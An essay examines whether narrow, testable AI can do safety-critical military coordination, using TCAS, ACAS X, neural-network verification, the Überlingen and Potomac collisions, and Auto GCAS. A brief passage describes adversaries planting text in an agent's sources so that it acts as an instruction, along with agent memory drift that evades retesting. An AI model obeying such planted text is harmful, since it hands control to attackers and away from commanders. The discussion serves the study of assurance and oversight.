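# Whether narrow, controllable AI can do safety-critical military coordination

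## Narrow systems, control and coordination: the terms and the question

Military coordination means arranging the actions of many units, such as aircraft, radars, missile batteries, ships or soldiers with radios, so that they stay out of each other's way and serve one aim. Staff officers have long done this with maps, timetables and spoken orders, and they still do much of it. For decades they have also used decision-support systems, which are programs that process data to help someone decide. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates these systems to the 1970s, when most of them ran on intricate decision trees.

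The war in Ukraine shows how much militaries now have to coordinate. Ukrainian forces field around 400 types of drone and use hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and a single strike by a small piloted drone can occupy three to six people. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives these figures. Ukraine coordinates its operations with a software program called Delta, which merges reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, keeps drones from interfering with one another, and helps units tell friend from foe. Bondar and Mande expect the volume of data and the pace of decisions to exceed what human operators can handle, and they want AI at the core of such software.

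Much military coordination is safety-critical, meaning a failure can kill people. If two aircraft receive the same altitude and route, they may collide. So it matters whether an AI system narrow enough to test and control can do this work, or whether the work requires a general-purpose model that nobody can fully test.

### The dilemma

The worry rests on two premises. The control premise is that people can control an AI system only if it is narrow. The open-endedness premise is that no narrow system can handle coordination in war, because nobody can list in advance the situations that will arise. Together they imply that no AI system people can control can do this coordination. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise.

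Advocates of purpose-built software reject the premise that coordination is open-ended, at least for most of the work, because they think engineers can break it into tasks they can specify.

The US government has in effect given up the control premise. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered agencies to make frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models, "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". The memorandum also requires every AI technology the agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This doesn't show that anyone can meet the requirement, and Trump told the agencies to prioritise research into controllability, which suggests that the methods are unfinished.

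One can also accept both premises and leave the hard part to people. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, comes close to this view. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised fire on an enemy position after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to it. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos grants that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but wants machines in close ground combat only to inform the decision to kill. The incident is also evidence against relying on human judgment alone, because a trained human with every advantage got it wrong, and Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. Leaving judgment to people also does not reduce the shortage of people and time that Bondar and Mande describe.

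Both premises are imprecise because "narrow", "control" and "coordination" can each mean several things, and the strength of the argument depends on which meanings the speaker intends.

### What makes a system narrow

A narrow system is software for one specified task, with defined inputs and outputs. Programmers may write its rules by hand, or it may learn them from data. A general-purpose model learns from broad data and can be used for many tasks its makers never specified. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, are the main example.

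Task-specific and general-purpose AI systems are trained differently. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that developers of a task-specific system start with a task and a set of examples with known right answers, while developers of a general-purpose model train it to fill in missing words in enormous amounts of text. The general-purpose model thereby learns an internal representation of language that is useful for many other tasks. On their account, it remains general-purpose even after developers fine-tune it (train it further) for a single task.

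That classification suits lawmakers, but it leaves out much of what matters for military use. A system can be narrow in at least four ways: in its task, its inputs, its authority to act, and its ability to learn while in use. A neural network that only labels vehicles in aerial photographs and does not learn after delivery is narrow in all four ways, even though nobody wrote its rules by hand.

Authority is the dimension commanders can most easily restrict. Anduril, a US arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission cycle by itself. But an operator reportedly still makes the final decision on each attack in the field, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The drone's permission is deliberately narrower than its abilities. An army could likewise restrict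 a language model to choosing from a short list of commands.

Inputs and learning are harder to restrict. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines both problems in agents, meaning general-purpose models that pursue a goal over many steps using software tools and memory. An agent can select its own sources, and an enemy can plant text in one of them that the model treats as an instruction. Checking the format of incoming data will not catch this. To illustrate the problem with learning, the paper describes a hypothetical agent that maintains the picture of the sea around a group of warships. It carries its memory from one watch to the next and mixes what the sensors observed with what it inferred, so the relieving officer cannot tell the two apart. The system no longer behaves as it did when it was tested,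 but nothing prompts a new test because the software version has not changed.

### Two senses of control

A controllable system behaves predictably in the conditions it was built for, can affect only a limited range of things, and can be corrected by its operators in time to make a difference. People who argue about controlling AI often mean only part of this, and they confuse two senses in particular.

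One kind of control is over aims, meaning that the system does not pursue aims of its own. This is close to what the White House memorandum calls "steerability", the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. The other kind is control in operation, meaning that the people in charge understand what the system is doing and can stop it in time. The memorandum calls this "controllability" and defines it as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That definition leaves out time, which is usually the limiting factor in air combat.

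Operators can fail to control a system even when it has no aims of its own. The Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had no such aims, yet their crews did not prevent the shots. So the fact that simple software cannot scheme does not show that it is safe.

Problems with a system's aims can also prevent people from controlling it in operation. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that reorders priorities between levels of command as a campaign develops. It might do this because of new intelligence or because it has misread what the commander wants. The new priorities look the same in both cases, so a commander with a working off switch would not know whether to use it.

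Richard and colleagues say that an operator needs awareness, authority, time and an accurate mental model of the system to be a real check on it. Discussions of autonomous weapons reduce these requirements to two phrases. A system with a human "in" the loop does not attack until a person approves the target, while one with a human "on" the loop attacks unless a person steps in. Just Security matches these roughly to two Pentagon categories, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons.

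US policy has not relied on either phrase. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the current version of the Pentagon's rules, pointed out that the existing rules did not contain the phrase "human in the loop". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires a weapon to finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for further input. Weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, and that target objects rather than people, can skip the special senior review if an operator supervises them. The Pentagon thus requires the least extra scrutiny where the task is tightly defined and the operator has very little time.

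More time would not solve everything, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a problem known as automation bias. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, reports an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and co-authors that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, since a machine that often fails keeps its operators alert. This makes oversight hard to measure, because approval rates rise both when a system improves and when officers stop checking its recommendations. Richard and colleagues therefore want militaries to record how often operators reject a recommendation, and why.

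### Four levels of coordination

Suppose a brigade has a dozen drones, two artillery batteries and a helicopter working in one valley. Its coordination problems come at four levels.

The lowest level of coordination is avoiding conflicts. The helicopter must not cross the path of the shells, and no two drones may occupy the same airspace at once. The next level is allocating resources, which means deciding which drone watches which road and which battery takes which target. The third is planning sequences of actions in which each step depends on the ones before it. The brigade might jam a radar, fly the helicopter in while the radar is blind, and move infantry once the helicopter has landed. Soldiers call a proposal that states which units do what, and in what order, a course of action. The highest level is judging what should be done at all: whether to attack this valley, whether the people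 on the road are fighters, whether to hold fire. Battle management, the minute-by-minute direction of sensors, aircraft and weapons during a fight, mostly involves the two lowest levels, along with some planning.

It gets harder to say what a correct answer is as one goes up. Anyone can check afterwards whether two aircraft came too close. An allocation can be scored once somebody has decided what each target is worth. A computer can verify that a plan has enough fuel and that its timings fit, but it can hardly verify that no better plan existed. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can bring closer, and mysteries, which have none. Identifying an enemy vehicle is a puzzle, while predicting what the enemy intends and choosing one's own course of action are mysteries. A plan's outcome doesn't show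 whether the plan was good, because the best one available may fail and another may work by coincidence. Pfaff thinks ordinary reliability testing works well enough for puzzles but poorly for mysteries.

On this view, the open-endedness premise is plainly true at the top level and doubtful at the bottom. Advocates of narrow systems therefore have a reasonable position, provided the levels can be cleanly separated.

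Outputs of the same type may not be equivalent. Richard and colleagues give an example in which an agent proposes two changes to units' tasks. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts outputs by type would class both as unit reassignments and consider one sample enough to cover them. The difference between them depends on the purpose of the operation, which belongs to a higher level.

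In their other example, three agents separately plan supply, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is valid on its own, but the three assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. The fault appears only when someone puts the plans together, and human staffs used to catch such faults by talking to each other. Richard and colleagues have language-model agents in mind, but three narrow optimisers with no shared assumptions would fail in the same way.

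### Why narrowness makes assurance easier

Assurance is evidence, gathered before use, that a system meets a stated safety requirement. Richard and colleagues add that evidence alone is not enough. An assurance case needs a claim about the system, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument that the test results will hold in the field. That argument is harder to make for a broad system.

Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators of a narrow system know what to measure, can define the inputs the system will receive, and can repeat each other's tests. Engineers call the range of conditions for which they designed and tested a system its operating envelope. Makers of self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain", and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the idea to AI in general. A car's domain is fairly easy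 to state in terms of weather, road types and speeds, but a domain is harder to state for a battlefield, where an enemy is working to change the conditions.

A narrow system is not necessarily good, but its narrowness makes it feasible to find out whether it is. Wood and colleagues mention the facial recognition that the company Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine, a narrow tool whose overall reliability remains unclear.

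The number of trials needed to verify a system's reliability depends on the failure rate that testers want to rule out. If a system fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a system failing at rate p would pass them all at most 5% of the time. That means (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which for small p gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A limit of one failure in a thousand requires 2,995 trials without a failure, and the documentation for the software library *reliability* gives the same number. A limit of one in a million requires about 3 million trials, which would take nearly six years at one trial a minute, and a single failure would mean the test no longer supported that limit with 95% confidence. A test plan that allows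 one failure needs about 4.7/p trials.

US military testers also use a "three times rule", which is easy to confuse with this one. They run a system for three times the required average time between failures and allow one failure, according to STAT T&E COE (2013), a US defence centre for test statistics. A drone that must average 100 hours between failures would fly for 300 hours. The rule gives only 80% confidence.

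The 3/p figure holds only for the conditions that the testers sampled. Three million runs without a failure in good weather don't show how the system will perform in dust, and an enemy will look for conditions the testers left out. The number of trials needed therefore grows with the range of conditions the system must handle. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and a separate one-in-a-thousand guarantee for each combination would take about 3 million trials in total. Testers reduce that number by assuming that only a few factors interact at a time, or that similar inputs produce similar behaviour. The two unit reassignments upset these assumptions.

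The trials must also be independent. Each step an agent takes depends on the ones before it, so an early error can affect the rest of the run, and an agent with memory carries effects from one run into another. A thousand such runs may therefore provide much less information than a thousand independent trials.

Richard and colleagues drew 240 testing practices from 26 mostly Western military documents and found that the practices rest on eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken. They conclude that the published record does not support broad claims about how agents behave. It seems possible to support narrower claims if the methods mature, for instance that an agent is trustworthy in one bounded role, or that a checker blocks certain actions. They reasoned from the properties of agents and ran no experiments, and classified programmes may be further along. If they are right, the control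 premise holds in a modified form, in which people may be able to control a general-purpose model to the extent that they narrow its use.

Formal verification replaces the counting with a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range, such as never commanding an altitude below 500 feet. Someone must state the property exactly. "Carry out the commander's intent" is too vague to prove anything about, so Richard and colleagues would reserve proofs for the limits of the envelope. Engineers can enforce such limits with a run-time guard, a simple, verified program that monitors a complex one and takes over when the complex program is about to cross a safety limit. The guard may be narrow even if the program it monitors is not.

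Narrow systems are prone to brittleness, meaning that they tend to fail on unusual or ambiguous inputs their designers did not foresee. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, recommends a narrow tool wherever one is viable, but acknowledges that in many cases no narrow tool will be. The White House memorandum distinguishes reliability, which is performance without failure under given conditions, from robustness, which extends to conditions outside the intended ones. Narrow systems can offer good evidence of reliability. A general-purpose model is attractive because it might be robust, since it will produce a sensible-looking response to nearly any input.

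*Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that generative models produce likely continuations of patterns in their training data, and that nothing in that training enforces hard constraints or protects the models in rare conditions where many things go wrong together. It quotes the engineer Missy Cummings, who calls generative AI "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". This objection applies most strongly to a model that controls a weapon directly, and less to one whose every proposal must pass a verified guard, although a guard that checks only altitude can still let a bad plan through.

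## Collision avoidance between aircraft

Airliners carry a computer called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which can direct pilots to climb or descend out of another aircraft's way. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two computers exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. TCAS is hand-written software with a single task, and it acts within a minute, without a controller on the ground. It is the clearest case of a narrow system doing safety-critical coordination, though only at the lowest of the four levels, avoiding conflicts.

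A booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, traces the development of TCAS to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Congress ordered airlines to install TCAS after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. US airliners with more than 30 seats must now carry TCAS II, the version that recommends manoeuvres.

### How TCAS separates two aircraft

Most aircraft in busy airspace have a transponder, a radio that automatically answers queries from radar stations. TCAS sends its own queries to nearby transponders. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and the reply usually includes the altitude. TCAS compares successive replies to work out how fast the gap is closing.

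The computer then divides the range by the closing speed. Two jets 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 24 seconds left (6/900 of an hour). Engineers call this time tau, and they prefer it to distance because 6 miles is harmless between jets flying side by side. The computer also divides the difference in altitude by the vertical closing speed. It normally issues an alert only if both times are below a threshold.

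The thresholds depend on altitude. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic" when 40 seconds remain. This traffic advisory means the pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet. At 25 seconds they get a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb", which they should follow at once. From 20,000 feet upwards, the thresholds are 48 and 35 seconds.

Tau works badly when two aircraft approach each other slowly. When they are half a nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots, tau is still 90 seconds, although a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. The designers therefore added an alert whenever the aircraft come within a set distance, whatever their closing speed, and set similar limits for vertical separation. For a resolution advisory between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the horizontal limit is 0.55 nautical miles.

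To choose between a climb and a descent, the computer projects two flight paths up to the moment of closest approach. In one, the pilot starts to climb within five seconds and reaches 1,500 feet per minute, and in the other the pilot descends at the same rate. The computer selects the path with more vertical separation, unless that path crosses the other aircraft's altitude and the other path gives enough separation (300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude) without crossing it. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre that achieves the required separation.

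If both aircraft have TCAS II, their computers exchange messages once a second. When one computer selects a climb, its message restricts the other aircraft to downward manoeuvres. Usually one computer detects the threat slightly earlier, and the other selects the opposite direction. If both detect it at once and both select a climb, the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a number that identifies each aircraft, reverses its selection. This tie-break is arbitrary, but it works as long as both computers apply it.

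TCAS depends on a well-defined operating envelope. Its designers assumed closing speeds of up to 1,200 knots, vertical closing speeds of up to 10,000 feet per minute, and at most 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles. They also assumed that other aircraft would cooperate. TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, and it cannot recommend a manoeuvre against one that does not report its altitude. This seriously limits military use, because enemy aircraft will not answer TCAS queries and friendly aircraft may be trying to stay hidden.

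The FAA's safety studies estimate that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of what they would be without it, though it also causes a few that would not otherwise have happened. These estimates depend on accurate altitude reports and on pilots responding as the software was designed for. Developers tuned the logic with millions of simulated encounters because near-collisions are too rare to measure in flight trials. Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours in 1982, with the displays hidden from the pilots. By the 3/p rule, even 900 faultless hours would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 300 hours.

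Some faults that the simulations had missed appeared once the system was in service. One advisory, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", always called for a slower climb or descent, but some pilots climbed or descended faster instead, which brought the aircraft closer together. Version 7.1, whose standard dates from 2008, replaced it with "Level off, level off". Because the system was so narrow, investigators could trace the problem to a single phrase, which the designers could then change.

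### ACAS X: working out the best action in advance

The TCAS rules have accumulated many special conditions, and it is hard to foresee how a new one will interact with the rest. The designers of its successor, ACAS X, instead specified what the system should achieve and had a computer derive the rules.

The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of repeated decisions under uncertainty that consists of states, actions, probabilities and penalties. For two airliners, a state includes the difference in height, both vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the advisory currently in force. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. The probabilities describe how likely each next state is after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the aircraft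 got there. The penalties reflect what the designers want to avoid, with a very high penalty for a near-collision and lower ones for alerting the crew or reversing an earlier advisory.

The computer then solves this equation for every state s and action a:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the expected total penalty for taking action a in state s and the best actions afterwards. C(s, a) is the immediate penalty. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum is over all possible next states, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards in small time steps to fill in a large table of expected total penalties. In flight, the software looks up the current state and chooses the action with the lowest expected total penalty, averaging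 over several states if the sensor data fit more than one.

Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. If waiting leaves a 3% risk of a near-collision and climbing now leaves 0.5%, the expected penalties are 0.03 and 0.015, so the system advises a climb. If waiting leaves only a 1% risk, its expected penalty is 0.01, which is lower than that of climbing. The designers have to state how many unnecessary alerts they will accept to prevent one near-collision, a trade-off that is implicit in dozens of thresholds in TCAS. But the quality of the table depends on the accuracy of the assumed probabilities, and an aircraft may get poor advice if it behaves in a way that has almost zero probability in the model.

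In FAA safety studies that simulated both systems on real-world encounters, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% over TCAS II and cut alerts by 65%, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board. Nobody has measured the effect in service, because no airline was using ACAS Xa when the report came out in January 2026, although the technical standard had been complete since 2018. European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify in Europe. No rule requires airlines to switch.

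### Neural networks for unmanned aircraft, and what proofs about them cover

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also recommend turns. Its table has to cover directions, headings and speeds in the horizontal plane, and an early table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table, and the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. They are still narrow, because they only score a fixed set of turns.

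*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the research version, which has 45 networks, each with 300 artificial neurons in six layers. Each network uses five numbers about the positions and movements of the two aircraft to score five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn. The option with the lowest score becomes the advisory.

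Compressing the table into a network created a new safety problem. Engineers can check every entry in a table, but a network also scores the infinitely many situations between the entries, and some of those scores may be badly wrong. Testing sample points cannot rule this out, so researchers turned to formal verification.

The network is hard to check because of its neurons, which use a function called a ReLU. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is on and passes the sum along. If it is negative, the neuron is off and passes along zero. For any fixed combination of on and off neurons, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, but 300 neurons allow 2^300 combinations, far too many to check one by one.

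In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*, a method that makes many of these checks unnecessary. It extends a standard algorithm for linear problems and splits a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases only when it has to. They tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, with mixed results:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 of 45 networks; time ran out on 4 |
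| Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option | Proved for 1 of 36 networks; counterexamples in 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Does not advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Does not advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advises a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
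| Intruder far away (two properties) | Advises "clear of conflict" | Both proved, on one network each |
| Large vertical separation | Never advises a strong turn | Time ran out |
| Large vertical separation, after a weak left turn | Advises "clear of conflict" or the same turn | Counterexample found |
| Intruder near, after a weak right turn | Advises a strong left turn | Proved for the one network tested |

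These results are narrower than the descriptions suggest. The property about an approaching intruder applies to aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, when one flies at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. They close at over 1,900 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. The proof shows that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" in that situation. It doesn't show that any turn would still help, or that the network gave good advice 20 seconds earlier.

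Verification tools have since become much faster. Many now calculate guaranteed limits on each layer's output and split the problem only when those limits are too loose. For example, a tool might need to prove that ReLU(x) − x is never negative when x lies between −1 and 2. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, so bounding each term on its own gives a range of −2 to 3, which is too loose. If the tool splits the problem into positive and negative x, the result is exactly 0 in the first case and between 0 and 1 in the second, which completes the proof. Modern tools do this for thousands of neurons at once on graphics processors.

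Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025. Eleven entered in 2026. The benchmarks still include the ten ACAS Xu properties, which are divided into 186 problems. Some of these originally took days to run, and others never finished. The 2026 organisers allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

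The benchmarks also include larger networks, but the properties to be proved cover a narrower range of inputs as the networks grow. One benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the property concerns small changes to the pixels of a particular photograph, sometimes just one pixel. By contrast, a set of control problems requires the tools to prove safety over the entire range of possible states, but these problems have only two to six state variables. The tools can still fail on medium-sized networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's winning tool, given 1,000 seconds per problem, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems. Those problems involved image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify.

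None of this comes close to proving that a large language model is safe. The competition's language benchmark uses a language model to turn sentences into lists of numbers, and the tools then verify a separate classifier with a single layer of 128 hidden neurons. Such a classifier could serve as a filter on a larger system. One obstacle to verifying a general-purpose model is its size, and another is that nobody has stated exactly what the proof should show.

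Even a correct proof about ACAS Xu covers only one network's response at one instant. It does not show that the sensors reported the right position, that the aircraft turned in time or that a series of advisories added up to a safe path. Many proofs also assume exact numbers, while aircraft computers round them, so a borderline case can give a different result in flight. The tools themselves may contain bugs, which is why the organisers include problems with known answers and deduct 150 points for a wrong result, against 10 awarded for a right one.

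### Überlingen, 2002: two sources of instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. Both aircraft had working TCAS units, which issued compatible advisories. The official German report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute from the recorders.

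Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet. Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews heard "Traffic, traffic". Seven seconds later an air traffic controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev to descend quickly. The crew had just begun to push the nose down when TCAS issued the resolution advisories "Climb" to the Tupolev and "Descend" to the Boeing. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order, and the Tupolev kept descending.

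The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and descended too. They reported this to Zurich 13 seconds before the collision, but another aircraft called at the same time and the controller missed the report. He believed he had solved the problem and turned to a late arrival on another screen. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster.

According to the BFU, the controller's order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The aircraft would also have moved apart if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. TCAS had no access to the controller's instructions, and he could not see its advisories.

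The BFU found that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew did not simply break a clear rule. It also blamed the company that ran the control centre, which for years had let one controller work alone at night while the other rested. On the night of the collision, technicians had also switched off the main telephone system and put the radar into a reduced mode without its visual collision warning. The controller was present throughout but lacked the information and time to supervise the aircraft.

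The FAA's guidance now explicitly tells pilots to follow an advisory that contradicts a controller, unless following it would be dangerous or they can see the other aircraft and are sure of avoiding it. Normally giving the machine priority over the controller in this narrow task is the opposite of the usual advice about automation bias. It makes sense because the two aircraft's computers have exchanged their planned manoeuvres, while a crew that improvises may counteract the other crew's manoeuvre.

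The other remedy was a change to the software. TCAS could already reverse its advisories when an encounter changed, but it handled encounters badly when two aircraft close in height were both descending and only one crew was following its advisory. European experts proposed a correction in 2004, and engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped evaluate it with simulations designed to stress-test the logic (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). The correction became part of version 7.1, whose standard appeared six years after the accident.

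### Washington, 2025: a limit nobody had revised

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The airliner's TCAS worked as designed and issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact. The aircraft were then about a nautical mile apart and closing at roughly 200 knots, which gives a tau of 18 seconds.

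No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS II suppresses them below 900 feet during a descent and the airliner was already at about 450 feet. Its pilots had learned not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and they were busy turning towards the runway. The helicopter had no TCAS. Its crew had told the controller they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it. The controller later told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter's pilots was pressing the transmit switch at that moment, which blocked the key words.

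The 900-foot limit once made sense because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger advisories in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so these false alarms can now be filtered out, but nobody lowered the limit, and it carried over to ACAS Xa.

The NTSB had MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulate the encounter with different equipment. The laboratory ran each set-up at least 100 times with varying errors in the position data, and counted a near-collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With advisories allowed down to an altitude of 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 65% with TCAS and by more than 90% with ACAS Xa. An unmodified ACAS Xa would have given a traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier but still no instruction to climb. ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development,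 would have cut the risk by more than half if the Black Hawk had carried it.

These figures apply to a single encounter, assuming that pilots obey every resolution advisory within five seconds. They don't show how many unnecessary alerts a lower limit would cause at other airports, or whether a sudden manoeuvre at 300 feet could itself be dangerous. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether it can lower the limit safely, and to require ACAS X on airliners.

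Software was only one factor. The board's main finding, AVweb reports, was that a helicopter route ran close to a runway approach without procedures to keep the traffic apart. Ground receivers had already recorded about 15 resolution advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport. An advisory does not necessarily mean a near-collision, as FAA slides from 2024 point out, but neither the FAA nor the airline was using these records to look for a dangerous pattern. A system designed for certain traffic conditions protects people only if someone keeps checking that those conditions still hold.

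The accident also shows why cooperative systems are awkward for armed forces. Newer collision-avoidance equipment relies partly on ADS-B, a signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its own position. Under Army rules, crews were to leave it off on sensitive missions, and this training flight counted as one. The missing broadcast made no difference here, because the airliner could not receive it and the helicopter's transponder was answering TCAS queries. With equipment that does use the signal, a crew that leaves the broadcast off for secrecy gives up some protection.

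### Certifying software that has learned

TCAS went through conventional certification, in which engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test that code. This doesn't work for a neural network, because nobody can point to the weights that implement "turn right", and testing every line of code shows little when the same few lines carry out all the network's calculations. The requirements are partly contained in the training data, so a regulator also needs evidence that the data cover the operating envelope.

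The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has described such evidence most fully. In its 2024 guidance on systems that assist a human or work alongside one, the agency asks developers to define the operating envelope and to show that their data represent it and that the trained model behaves stably within it. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

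Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been drafting an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing machine-learning components that regulators can approve. The drafts cover only models that developers train before delivery and then freeze, which excludes any system that keeps learning in flight.

Formal proofs could supply part of the evidence. Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark to the verification competition for this reason, with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Developers can also put a run-time guard around a network they cannot fully verify. Both approaches need an exact limit, which is unusually easy to state for two aircraft on a collision course.

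## Learned fighter pilots inside fixed safety limits

An exact limit is even easier to state for an aircraft and the ground, because the ground doesn't move. Fighter pilots still fly undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because they have fainted in a hard turn, lost their sense of which way is up or fixed their attention on a target. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that takes control from the pilot just before a crash becomes unavoidable.

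Unlike TCAS, which only issues instructions to the crew, Auto GCAS flies the aircraft itself. Engineers can use the same kind of safeguard to limit software that has learned to fly, even if nobody can verify what the software learned.

### Auto GCAS: acting at the last safe moment

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, Auto GCAS uses GPS to place the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with the terrain plus a safety buffer. The software takes control from the pilot only when the path no longer clears the buffer. The F-16 version always recovers the same way, by rolling the aircraft until its wings are level and pulling up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is going to clear the terrain.

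*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9g over Arizona. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over and levelled it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

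The designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second, and preventing collisions third. "Do no harm" means, among other things, that the software must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. "Do not interfere" rules out recoveries during landing and lets the pilot turn the system off. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection.

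Hobbs and colleagues say this ranking was critical to getting pilots to accept the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off and lose its protection. To find out how late a recovery should begin, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not annoy an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

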